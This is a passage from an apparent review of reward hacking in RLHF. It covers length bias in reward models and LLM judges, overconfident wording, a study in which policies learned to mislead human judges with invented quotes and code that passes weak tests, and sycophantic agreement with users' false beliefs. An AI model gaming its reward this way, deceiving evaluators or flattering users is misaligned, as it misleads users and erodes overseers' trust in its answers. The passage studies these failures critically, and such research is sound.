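The timing of the growth in length is better evidence for simplicity bias. In the dialogue experiment, answers almost doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass through the data, and the win rate, with GPT-4 as judge, peaked at that point. Park and colleagues then changed the loss so that the model learned less from pairs in which the longer answer had won and more from pairs in which the shorter one had. With this change, length barely rose at first, and the win rate kept improving for two full passes. The final model beat the ordinary one with answers little more than half as long. The policy seems to have learned to write longer answers first, and discouraging this let it keep learning about quality, which takes longer.

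### Leaderboards that rewarded length

Developers also compare finished models using other language models as judges, and these judges can share the bias toward longer answers. AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark in 2024, gave each model 805 instructions and had GPT-4 Turbo compare its answers with those of a fixed reference model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the reference model to be either as concise or as detailed as possible. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% with the concise prompt and 64.3% with the detailed one.

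They corrected for this with a regression:

P(model wins) = σ(model term + φ · tanh(length difference / s) + instruction term)

The model term measures how good the model is overall, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. In the middle term, φ measures how much the judge's choice depends on length, s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and the tanh function makes very large differences count for little more than moderate ones. After fitting the formula, Dubois and colleagues set the length difference to zero and recalculated the win rates, which were now 41.9% and 51.6% for the two prompts.

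After the correction, a 2023 version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers rose 20 places, and Claude 3 Opus rose five. A version of the open model Mistral, whose answers were nearly twice as long as Claude's, fell eight. Open models trained with RLHF lost the most, perhaps because their developers had been optimizing for the benchmark. The benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on votes by human users, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with only 38 models in common the improvement could be chance (p = 0.07).

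All these results are from 2023 and 2024, and the models in them are obsolete. The bias still appears in more recent measurements, but mostly in small open reward models. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, had GPT-4o mini lengthen or shorten answers while keeping their meaning. They then checked whether the rewrites changed which answer in a pair a reward model with 3 billion parameters scored higher. In 47% of nearly 50,000 pairs, more than half of the rewrites did. This figure would probably be lower for ordinary data, because they selected only pairs in which the longer answer was preferred.

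A second test used pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. A standard reward model scored the shorter answer higher in only 25% of these pairs. Retraining on the rewritten answers raised this to about 50%, which is no better than chance. The retraining had removed the model's bias towards length, but its scores still did not reflect whatever people had liked about the short answers.

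These figures say little about today's leading assistants, whose reward models are private, and some newer public reward models even penalize verbosity.

### When a longer answer is a better answer

Length is an exploit only if it raises the reward more than the improvement in the answer justifies. People often want detail, and a detailed answer has to be longer. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tries to separate the two by dividing quality into *desirability* and *information mass*. Desirability covers things like correctness and consistency and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which the paper estimates with an entropy measure.

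As a judge, GPT-4 rated original answers above longer versions that repeated the same answer three times or added broad, unrelated material, so it wasn't simply favoring length. It rated answers that covered more relevant points above the originals, and the originals above concise answers. Ten reward models all produced the same ranking, with detailed answers highest, originals in the middle and concise answers lowest.

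Hu and colleagues present the scores of the ten reward models as evidence of length bias, but their human judges had the same preferences. People chose the detailed answer over the original 62% of the time and the concise answer only 11% of the time. The order of the scores alone therefore does not show that any of the reward models was wrong. Showing that would require comparing the size of the effect in the models and in people, and reward scores have no natural scale for that comparison.

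The same experiment shows a problem with length control. When the researchers prompted GPT-4 for answers that were detailed, relevant and logical, people preferred them to its ordinary answers 67% of the time. The length correction from Dubois and colleagues reduced the win rate to 49%, which would mean the prompt had achieved nothing. The correction treats everything that comes with length as bias, including information people wanted. Hu and colleagues instead compare each answer with a reference answer of similar length. By that measure, three sizes of one open model kept between 68% and 84% of their improvement from DPO, even though DPO had made their answers about 40% longer. This is only a rough estimate, because GPT-4 was the judge and the two win rates use different reference answers. Still, it suggests a much smaller role for length than the WebGPT results do.

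Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that the right length depends on the question. Someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old may want a long answer, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy probably wants a short one. On WebGPT, they found that two standard ways of removing length bias reduced a reward model's accuracy from 62% to 59% and 58%. The error rate rose from 19% to about 45% on prompts where annotators had chosen the longer answer, and fell from 64% to below 40% on the others.

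This result is less informative than it looks, because Bu and colleagues sorted the prompts by which answer had won. A reward model that stops rewarding length must do worse on pairs where the longer answer won, whether or not the annotators chose it for a good reason. Their own method, in which the reward model adjusts the weight given to length according to the prompt, is a better test of the idea. The resulting rewards had almost no overall correlation with length, but accuracy rose slightly, to 63%. With two other base models, accuracy was slightly lower than that of the uncorrected reward model but higher than that of the other corrections. So the right weight for length probably does depend on the prompt, but taking this into account improves accuracy only slightly at best.

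Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, divided their test pairs in the same way and drew the opposite conclusion. Raters had preferred the longer answer in 58% of pairs. They tested reward models based on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B. The Qwen-based model matched the raters' choice in 81% of the pairs where the longer answer had won, but in only 57% of those where the shorter answer had won. For the Gemma-based model, the figures were 81% and 48%. Zhao and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign that the models use a shortcut, and they consider it a success that their correction nearly removed the gap.

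However, an ideal guesser would show almost the same difference. Suppose the guesser knows that raters choose the longer answer 58% of the time, and would agree with them on 69% of pairs by reading the content alone. When the content gives no clear winner, the best guess is the longer answer. If the strength of the evidence from the content follows a bell curve, the guesser will be right about 79% of the time when the longer answer won and 57% of the time when the shorter one did. If the guesser's accuracy from content alone is 65% instead, the figures become 79% and 49%. These content accuracies were picked to fit the reward models' results, but each one reproduces two results. By this standard, both reward models relied on length only slightly more than was best for predicting their raters.

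A cue such as length can be a fair basis for guessing which answer is better and still be a bad thing to optimize. In the existing answers a reward model learns from, length is a sign of effort or detail, but a policy in training can add words without adding either and still be rewarded for the length. A reward model with a modest and even reasonable preference for length can therefore produce a policy that makes its answers unreasonably long.

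Removing the effect of length from rewards can help on one test and hurt on another. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) estimates the average reward at each length and subtracts it, with no retraining. This raised scores on the benchmark RewardBench by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models. Most of those models evidently weighted length too heavily for that benchmark, while the raters in Bu and colleagues' data did choose longer answers more often.

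### Which route the evidence supports

A reward model's preference for length could come from rater mistakes, ambiguous comparisons, or answers unlike any in the training data. The evidence for rater mistakes is the weakest. Raters chose the longer answer only 56% to 60% of the time in the human data above, and a genuine preference for detail could easily explain that. None of these studies checked how often the raters who picked the longer answer were wrong. RLCD used no human raters, and its reward model favoured length as much as the others did.

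The evidence much better supports ambiguity as the reason reward models favour length in the first place. Balancing the comparisons removed the correlation between length and reward on WebGPT and Stack, so the models must have learned it from the data. The correlation survived on RLCD, perhaps because the model had learned to reward signs of helpfulness, such as detail, that usually make a reply longer.

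How much longer the policy's answers become depends partly on how the reward model scores answers unlike those in its training data. On WebGPT, the policy's answers grew from 100 to 230 tokens, but answers in the training comparisons averaged 169, so at most about half of the growth was beyond familiar lengths. In the experiment with expert demonstrations, by contrast, continually updating the reward prevented about nine-tenths of the growth. The DPO models that doubled the length of their answers probably fall somewhere between these two cases, given how much of their implicit reward is arithmetic.

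How much the policy lengthens its answers also depends on whether the reward keeps rising linearly with length. Zhao and colleagues fitted a flexible curve to one reward model's scores and found that they rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in places dipped. The fit cannot establish whether the curve stays flat for answers several times longer than those in the data, and a policy under strong optimization is most likely to try answers of that length.

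## Confident tone and persuasive wrong answers

An answer can also score higher by sounding more certain than it should. This takes no extra words, and a policy may learn to do it when developers stop rewarding length.

### Rewarding confidence or punishing doubt

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, studied phrases that show how sure a speaker is. They read answers from nine language models and wrote search patterns for 76 expressions of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", and 105 hedges, such as "I'm not sure, maybe". They called an answer with neither, such as "It's Nouakchott", a plain statement.

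They then gave an open reward model questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's", with no city named. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. If these were complete answers, the Bradley-Terry formula would predict that people choose the plain one over the hedged one 99.7% of the time, and the emphatic one over the hedged one 94%.

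The human choices behind the reward model were far less lopsided. Zhou and colleagues searched the four preference datasets used to train it and found hedges in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, people chose plain texts 9% more often than emphatic ones. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. The raters therefore penalized hedging but did not favor emphasis. The reward model's much larger gaps may come partly from the test itself, since a bare "I think it's" is unlike the answers the model was trained on.

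How much a policy can gain by sounding confident depends on whether raters reward confidence or only punish doubt. If they rewarded confidence, a policy could keep raising its score by making stronger claims, much as it can by adding words. If they only punish doubt, the policy gains nothing more once it has removed its hedges and is making plain statements.

Readers treat plain statements as confident ones. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people questions about obscure capitals with the opening of an AI's answer, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. With hedged openings, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. A policy that deletes its hedges therefore gives much the same impression as one that claims to be certain. DeVilling (2025) points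 out in *The Polite Liar* that this can happen even if the model's internal probabilities are accurate. A model that is 70% sure of each answer, and right 70% of the time, still misleads people if it always writes "The answer is X".

A penalty on doubt could also explain why models sometimes sound emphatic. The nine models rarely expressed certainty or doubt unless prompted. When prompts encouraged them to, they used expressions of certainty in 20% of answers and hedges in 14%, and only 53% of the emphatic answers were correct. Such prompts discourage plain statements, so a policy that has learned to avoid hedges would use emphasis instead. The versions of GPT-3 trained without RLHF used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the RLHF version did the opposite.

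The raters weren't necessarily making a mistake. In the same experiment, hedged answers were correct only 32% of the time, so hedging was a fair sign of a worse answer. If that was also true in the preference datasets, which the study didn't check, raters had some reason to mark hedged answers down. As with length, though, a cue that helps raters judge answers can be a bad training target, because a model can delete "I think" from a wrong answer without correcting it.

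### Scores that reward models had never seen

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested a more explicit form of confidence by adding a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each of a set of answers from RewardBench. They drew high numbers at random from 7 to 10 and low numbers from 0 to 3. When two copies of an answer differed only in this line, the reward models consistently scored the copy with the high number higher, whether the answer was the better or the worse one in its original pair. When they gave the worse answers high numbers and the better answers low numbers, the models scored the worse answer higher much more often than before.

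Raters cannot have taught the models this preference directly, because preference datasets generally contain no confidence scores. The models may have learned to penalize hedging and extended that penalty to low scores, or pretraining may have linked high numbers with good work. Either way, the preference looks more like an error on unfamiliar text than a copy of a human mistake. Leng and colleagues also did not compare answers that had a score with the same answers without one, so their test does not show whether the models reward confidence or penalize doubt.

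They also trained policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. One run used an uncorrected reward model, and a quarter of its single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score. The resulting Llama policy got 10% of a set of school maths problems right when answering without writing out its working, and the published figures imply that it gave the maximum confidence score every time. It had been almost as overconfident before PPO. On common-sense questions, its average stated confidence appears to have risen from about 93% to nearly 100%.

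Leng and colleagues tried two fixes. One retrains the reward model to favour high confidence on answers that people chose and low confidence on answers they rejected. The other leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its score:

adjusted reward = r + 2 · (r − r̄) · (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the answer with its confidence line removed, r̄ is a running average of recent rewards, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose r̄ is 1. An answer with r = 2 and 90% stated confidence gets 2 + 2 · 1 · 0.4 = 2.8. An answer with r = 0 gets −0.8 if the stated confidence is 90%, but +0.8 if it is 10%. The policy therefore earns the most reward by stating high confidence in its better answers and low confidence in its worse ones.

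The researchers measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups. On common-sense questions answered directly, the error was 0.17 for the Llama policy after ordinary PPO, 0.12 with the retrained reward model and 0.05 with the adjusted formula. Accuracy stayed at about 77%, and scores on general chat benchmarks changed little.

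However, the policies had mostly learned to be less confident in general. On the same questions, the chance that a correct answer carried a higher stated confidence than a wrong one was 0.58 both after ordinary PPO and with the adjusted formula. Guessing would give 0.5. In most of the tests, this chance stayed below 0.6 with either fix. Neither fix checks whether an answer is true, so if the reward model overrates a convincing mistake, the policy learns to be confident about it.

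The results also complicate the claim that RLHF causes overconfidence. The paper describes ordinary PPO as making calibration worse, but PPO reduced the Llama model's calibration error in nine of twelve tests. Some of this reduction came from better answers. On maths problems with working shown, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26, although the model remained almost completely certain.

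### What judges miss

Confident wording can also hide mistakes from people looking for them. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed language models to write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers who had not seen the instructions checked the answers for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset. The table leaves out refusals.

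| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the most errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the assertive ones, the reverse of the actual order. The cautious answers had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer factual claims. The researchers' own judgments may also be somewhat biased, since they knew what they were testing, but the bias would have to be very large to explain a gap of 2.2% to 24.6%.

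This is much better evidence that raters make systematic errors than anything in the studies of length. For overall quality, they rated assertive answers slightly higher than ordinary ones and cautious answers lowest, which looks more like a penalty for doubt than a reward for confidence. Factual errors also affected these ratings much less than refusals did.

### Arguments that convince and are wrong

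The studies described so far varied wording by hand. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether a policy would learn on its own to make wrong answers more convincing.

Wen and colleagues trained policies on two tasks. In one, a policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. They trained one policy for this task with a general reward model, based on votes from Chatbot Arena, and another with a reward model based on human judgments of similar arguments. In the other task, a policy wrote short Python programs. They had noticed that people check programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests, an average of 34.

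They then hired 35 people to judge the arguments and ten students to judge the programs. The people judging arguments had three minutes for each and could read the passage. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it. None of the judges knew whether an answer came from before or after RLHF.

| | Passages, general reward | Passages, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
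| Change in approval (percentage points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Judges' error rate, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward, the judges did worse than chance. The last row uses only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions cannot explain the increase. Laziness cannot explain it either, because the judges used the full three minutes on the passages and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF.

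Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to reject. Some began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, or cited made-up evidence that had nothing to do with the question. After training, the arguments stuck to one side, used more plausible invented quotes and statistics, and contained subtler errors of reasoning. The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges relied more on running tests, and the wrong programs often passed all of them. One passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the judge's first test.

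When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness rose and approval of wrong answers increased much less, so the flawed reward seems to have caused most of the effect.

### A surface trick or a growing skill

The programming result can be explained without assuming that the policy learned anything about the judges. The policy was rewarded for passing easy tests, and the judges also wrote easy tests, so a policy that handles ordinary inputs but not difficult ones will pass both sets.

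The arguments are harder to classify. The rule "pick an option and defend it consistently" is short, but following it well takes ability, because the policy has to invent a quote that fits the passage and keep its reasoning coherent. Any model can pad an answer, but a stronger model can probably make a much better case for a false claim, though it will also be right more often. Wen and colleagues used only models with 7 billion parameters, so their results cannot show whether persuasiveness on false claims grows faster than accuracy.

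Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, also raise a serious objection to the study's design. They examined its code and found that the reward models never received the passages, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The policy received only the beginning of each passage, and GPT-4o judged that this was not enough to answer the question in more than 85% of cases. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the policy picked the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. It was apparently guessing and then defending the guess, which is a simple strategy even if some of the arguments were sophisticated.

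They then gave both models the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the new model and prompts but cut the passages as before, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as it had in the original setup.

These reruns do not settle whether wrong answers became more convincing. Chandna and colleagues counted reward hacking as absent if accuracy did not fall while the reward rose. A policy that kept guessing but argued better would pass that test, and so might one that was right 72% of the time and very persuasive when wrong. They did not repeat the human study or rerun training with the task-specific reward. The programming setup also cut off about 35% of the prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code,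 but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the result.

A forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that many companies also have to shorten texts, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates people without time to check a long document. The second point is reasonable for the reward model, but it does not explain why the policy should be unable to find the answer.

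The study therefore shows that when neither the policy nor its reward can identify the truth, optimization makes the policy more persuasive, because nothing else can improve. The study is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has the same effect when the truth is available, and the rerun suggests that a policy may then learn to be right instead. The original conditions could still recur on tasks too difficult for judges to check.

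### Overconfidence in current models

Work from 2026 shows that overconfidence persists, though unevenly. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small instruction-tuned models (3 to 9 billion parameters) state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) gave 15 models 200 questions and scored them by the squared difference between their stated probability and the outcome. Two models beat the human tester, while several did worse than a calibrated random guesser despite reasonable accuracy. Larger models and more reasoning generally improved scores, but the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones.

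The results also depend on the task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on the problem in its title. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher for wrong answers. It depended mostly on which model was answering. Confidence was more useful on a much harder task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed 13 after an audit and had it attempt the rest. When a conjecture it settled was compared with one it failed to settle, the settled one had the higher stated chance about 71% of the time.

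The evidence on the cause is still mixed. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites 2026 work by Xie and colleagues, which found that supervised fine-tuning tends to produce calibrated confidence, while PPO, DPO and a related method produce overconfidence by exploiting the reward. This finding fits the biased reward models that Leng and colleagues reported better than their mixed calibration results.

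A model's activations may also predict its accuracy better than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a direction in models' activations that gives a well-calibrated estimate of how likely an answer is to be correct. Stated confidence lies along a nearly perpendicular direction (cosine similarity below 0.04). Adjusting the activations so that stated confidence matched the internal estimate considerably reduced calibration error. Developers could in principle train for this match directly, whereas rewarding every hedge would also add doubt to correct answers and reduce accuracy.

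## Flattery and agreement with the user

Sycophancy depends on the user, because an answer that pleases one person may contradict another, whereas extra length and confident wording can raise an answer's score whoever is asking.

### One trait or several

Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for several behaviours. An assistant can agree with a false belief, for example when a user thinks that 18 − 12 is 5. It can flatter the user, for instance by calling an ordinary question brilliant. It can also drop a correct answer because the user doubts it.

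Agreeing with a user is helpful when the user is right, and praising a user's poem is fair when the poem deserves it. Changing an answer after a user objects can also be sensible. If an assistant is right only 60% of the time on some kind of question, an objection is real evidence of a mistake. Researchers testing for sycophancy therefore have to establish what the assistant should have said.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for separate representations of agreement and praise in the activations of several open models. They wrote simple arithmetic and factual questions that the models could answer, and varied whether the user's claim was correct and whether the response praised the user. They then computed activation directions for praise, agreement with false claims and agreement with true claims. Each direction was the average activation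 over responses that showed the behaviour minus the average over responses that did not.

In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the two agreement directions were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 they were nearly perpendicular, with a similarity of about 0.07. The praise direction was nearly perpendicular to both throughout. Adding a direction to the activations mostly changed the matching behaviour. Averaged over layers, adding the direction for agreement with false claims changed the rate of that behaviour by 17 percentage points and the rates of the other behaviours by about 1. The separation was less clean in a smaller Llama model, where adding the praise direction changed praise by 39 points and another behaviour by 8.

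This result complicates the idea that agreement is simple because it avoids checking the claim. A network that agreed with everything would need only the generic agreement signal in the early layers. The later layers also represented whether the claim was true, so the network apparently checked the claim anyway on easy questions. However, Qwen3-30B almost never agreed with false claims on these questions without steering, so the researchers presumably supplied the sycophantic responses themselves. The direction may partly represent the presence of a wrong answer in the text, regardless of why the answer is wrong.

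Models seem to differ in whether they represent different kinds of sycophancy separately. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared giving way on facts with giving way on opinions, where the assistant starts out neutral and ends up endorsing the user's view. They trained a classifier to recognize one kind from a model's activations and tested it on the other. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The classifiers scored 0.87 and 0.91 on the kind they weren't trained on in Gemma-3-12B, but only 0.61 and 0.70 in Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma seems to represent both kinds in much the same way, unlike Llama. Two models are too few to show what causes the difference.

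Sycophancy is therefore probably several separate traits in at least some networks. They could still have a common cause, since a reward for pleasing the user would strengthen all of them. But a developer who trains a model to stop endorsing errors cannot assume that it will also stop flattering users. Developers also may not be able to subtract a direction from a reward model just because it steers a policy, and sycophancy has resisted that kind of correction.

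### Five assistants in 2023

The best-known study of sycophancy, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023), found it in all five models tested: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. All five had been trained on human feedback.

In one test, the assistants commented on maths solutions, arguments and poems. Adding "I really like the argument" to the request made the comments more positive, and "I really dislike the argument" made them more negative, although the text was the same. In another test, the user responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The assistants often replaced correct answers with wrong ones, even when they reported high confidence. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

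A weak hint also affected the first answer. When the user added "I think the answer is [false answer] but I'm really not sure", accuracy fell by up to 27%. Llama 2 had the largest fall, and GPT-4 was the most robust.

In the last test, users asked for an analysis of a famous poem but named the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the wrong name without correcting it, though they could identify the real poet when asked. This is arguably a milder failure, since the users were asking about the poem's images, not its author.

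### Whether people prefer agreement

To see whether human feedback could be responsible, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's published comparisons for helpfulness. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. Then they fitted a regression:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … )

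Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is a fitted weight. The formula predicted 71.3% of the choices in held-out pairs, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was the strongest predictor in the main analysis. Sharma and colleagues list being authoritative, empathetic and relevant next, and truthfulness fifth. But no feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and matching beliefs did not always come first when they varied the analysis. The regression also cannot show that raters reward false agreement, because it compares equally truthful answers, and agreeing with the user may be reasonable when truthfulness is equal.

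They therefore tested false agreement directly, using 266 common misconceptions. A user stated the misconception and asked for a comment, and Claude 2's reward model scored a sycophantic answer against a correct one. When the correct answer was a bare denial, such as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me," the sycophantic answer scored higher 95% of the time. This is weak evidence of how the reward model weighs truth, because the sycophantic answers were also much more detailed. When the correct answer explained the mistake, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

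Crowdworkers also usually preferred the correct explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs, and they couldn't look anything up, so their mistakes are more likely to come from being persuaded than from being flattered, like those of the judges in the study by Wen and colleagues. The researchers also made the test deliberately difficult by generating 4,096 sycophantic answers to each misconception and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest.

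*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a newer study from Meta, distinguishes agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. A language model labeled whether each user's claim was valid and graded each answer on a seven-point scale, from strongly challenging the claim to explicitly endorsing it. In the table, the gap is the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

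| User's claim | Anthropic's comparisons | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claim | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets, and the overall preference for agreement was weak. In Anthropic's comparisons, this preference was much stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. That looks more like ambiguity in the data than rater error. People reward agreement mostly where it is appropriate, but a reward model could learn the simpler rule that agreement is good. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train reward models on the data to check it.

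Chatbot Arena differs in that its largest gap in the table is for claims the user got wrong. Its voters are ordinary users choosing between answers to their own questions, so they may be judging an answer about their own behaviour. Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values, and they slightly preferred less agreeable answers to such claims. The datasets differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but how developers collect preferences matters.

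Work on personal advice has found a similarly small preference. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that models show much more *social sycophancy* than people do, meaning that they protect the user's self-image, for instance by taking the user's side in a quarrel. The preferred answers in four preference datasets were more socially sycophantic than the rejected ones, but according to Bhattacharjee and colleagues the differences were small. Cheng and colleagues (2026) also found that sycophantic AI makes people less inclined to act prosocially and more dependent on it. An assistant that people depend on would presumably score well on usage metrics, so approval from real users might reward affirmation more than ratings from paid crowdworkers do.

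### Sycophancy before RLHF

If raters prefer agreement only slightly, RLHF may not be the main source of sycophancy. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) tested Anthropic's models on multiple-choice questions after the user had stated a view on politics, philosophy or language research. With two options, a model that ignored the user would match the user's view about half the time. The larger models strongly favoured the user's view even without RLHF. A thousand steps of RLHF changed the rate of agreement by less than 5%, although the reward model scored agreement higher.

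A forum post, *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size*, reports that two OpenAI base models, davinci and davinci-002, agreed with the user about 54% of the time on one test of sycophancy. Rewording the prompt changed the figures to 57% and 53%. GPT-4's base model also agreed 57% of the time. But two OpenAI models with further training, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, agreed more than 90% of the time on questions about language research.

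One possible explanation is that Anthropic had already trained its "no RLHF" models to imitate a polite and helpful assistant. Examples of polite assistants probably contain a good deal of agreement, so a model could learn sycophancy by imitating them, before any reward model scores its answers. This would also fit text-davinci-002, which OpenAI trained to imitate highly rated answers without using reinforcement learning. Human approval still affected that model by determining which answers it imitated.

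Sharma and colleagues tracked sycophancy during Claude 2's reinforcement learning and found that it was present from the start. As training continued, the model gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often, but not every kind of sycophancy increased. They also used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model. With this method, the answers repeated users' mistakes less often and depended less on users' hints. The same reward model can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the optimization method and the answers available.

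In another experiment, they told a model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 answers to each misconception and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Selecting answers this way reduced sycophancy, so the reward model generally favoured truthful answers. But on the hardest misconceptions, the chosen answer was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. A reward model that always preferred a truthful answer would have reduced that share to about 25%.

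Reinforcement learning can also remove sycophancy if the reward is not based on human approval. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) sampled a group of responses to the same true-or-false question. Each response contained an answer and a prediction of what share of the others would give that answer. The main part of the reward is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's actual share to its predicted share. If 60% of the group says "false" and the typical prediction was 50%, that answer earns log(0.6/0.5), or about 0.18. Another part rewards accurate predictions.

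The method uses neither human preferences nor correct answers. In the researchers' own test, under pressure, the model changed its answer 4% of the time, down from 23%, and its accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. So reinforcement learning itself does not create sycophancy, and whether it worsens sycophancy depends on the reward.

### How optimization amplifies agreement

Shapira and colleagues work out exactly when optimizing a reward increases agreement with false beliefs. They use the inverse of β, but the formulas here use the usual β, where a larger value means weaker optimization.

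Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let g be 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that corrects the user, so the average of g is the agreement rate. From the formula for the optimal policy, its agreement rate is the base policy's average of g · e^(r/β), divided by Z, which is the base policy's average of e^(r/β). Subtracting the base policy's own agreement rate gives the theorem:

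change in agreement = Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / Z

The covariance is positive when agreeing answers have a higher average weight e^(r/β) than correcting ones. This formula is exact for any β, unlike the weak-optimization rule from the same paper. When β is large, e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so the change is roughly Cov(g, r)/β, which is the weak-optimization rule.

Because every answer either agrees or corrects, the formula can be written using just two groups. Let p be the base policy's agreement rate, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average of e^(r/β) among agreeing and correcting answers. Then:

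new agreement rate = p · m₁ / (p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀)

Suppose every agreeing answer gets a reward of 1 and every correction gets 0. Then m₁ is e^(1/β) and m₀ is 1. At β = 1, m₁ is about 2.72, so a 30% base rate of agreement rises to 0.82/(0.82 + 0.70), or 54%. The table gives results for other values.

| Base agreement rate | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 76% | 96% |
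| 1% | 2.7% | 7% | 36% |

The small increases in the bottom row at β = 1 and β = 0.5 fit the earlier rule that weak optimization hardly shifts a rare trait. But optimization multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀ whatever the base rate, so strong enough optimization makes even a rare habit common. The rate of sycophancy before RLHF also matters, because the same reward has a much larger immediate effect on a model that already agrees 30% of the time.

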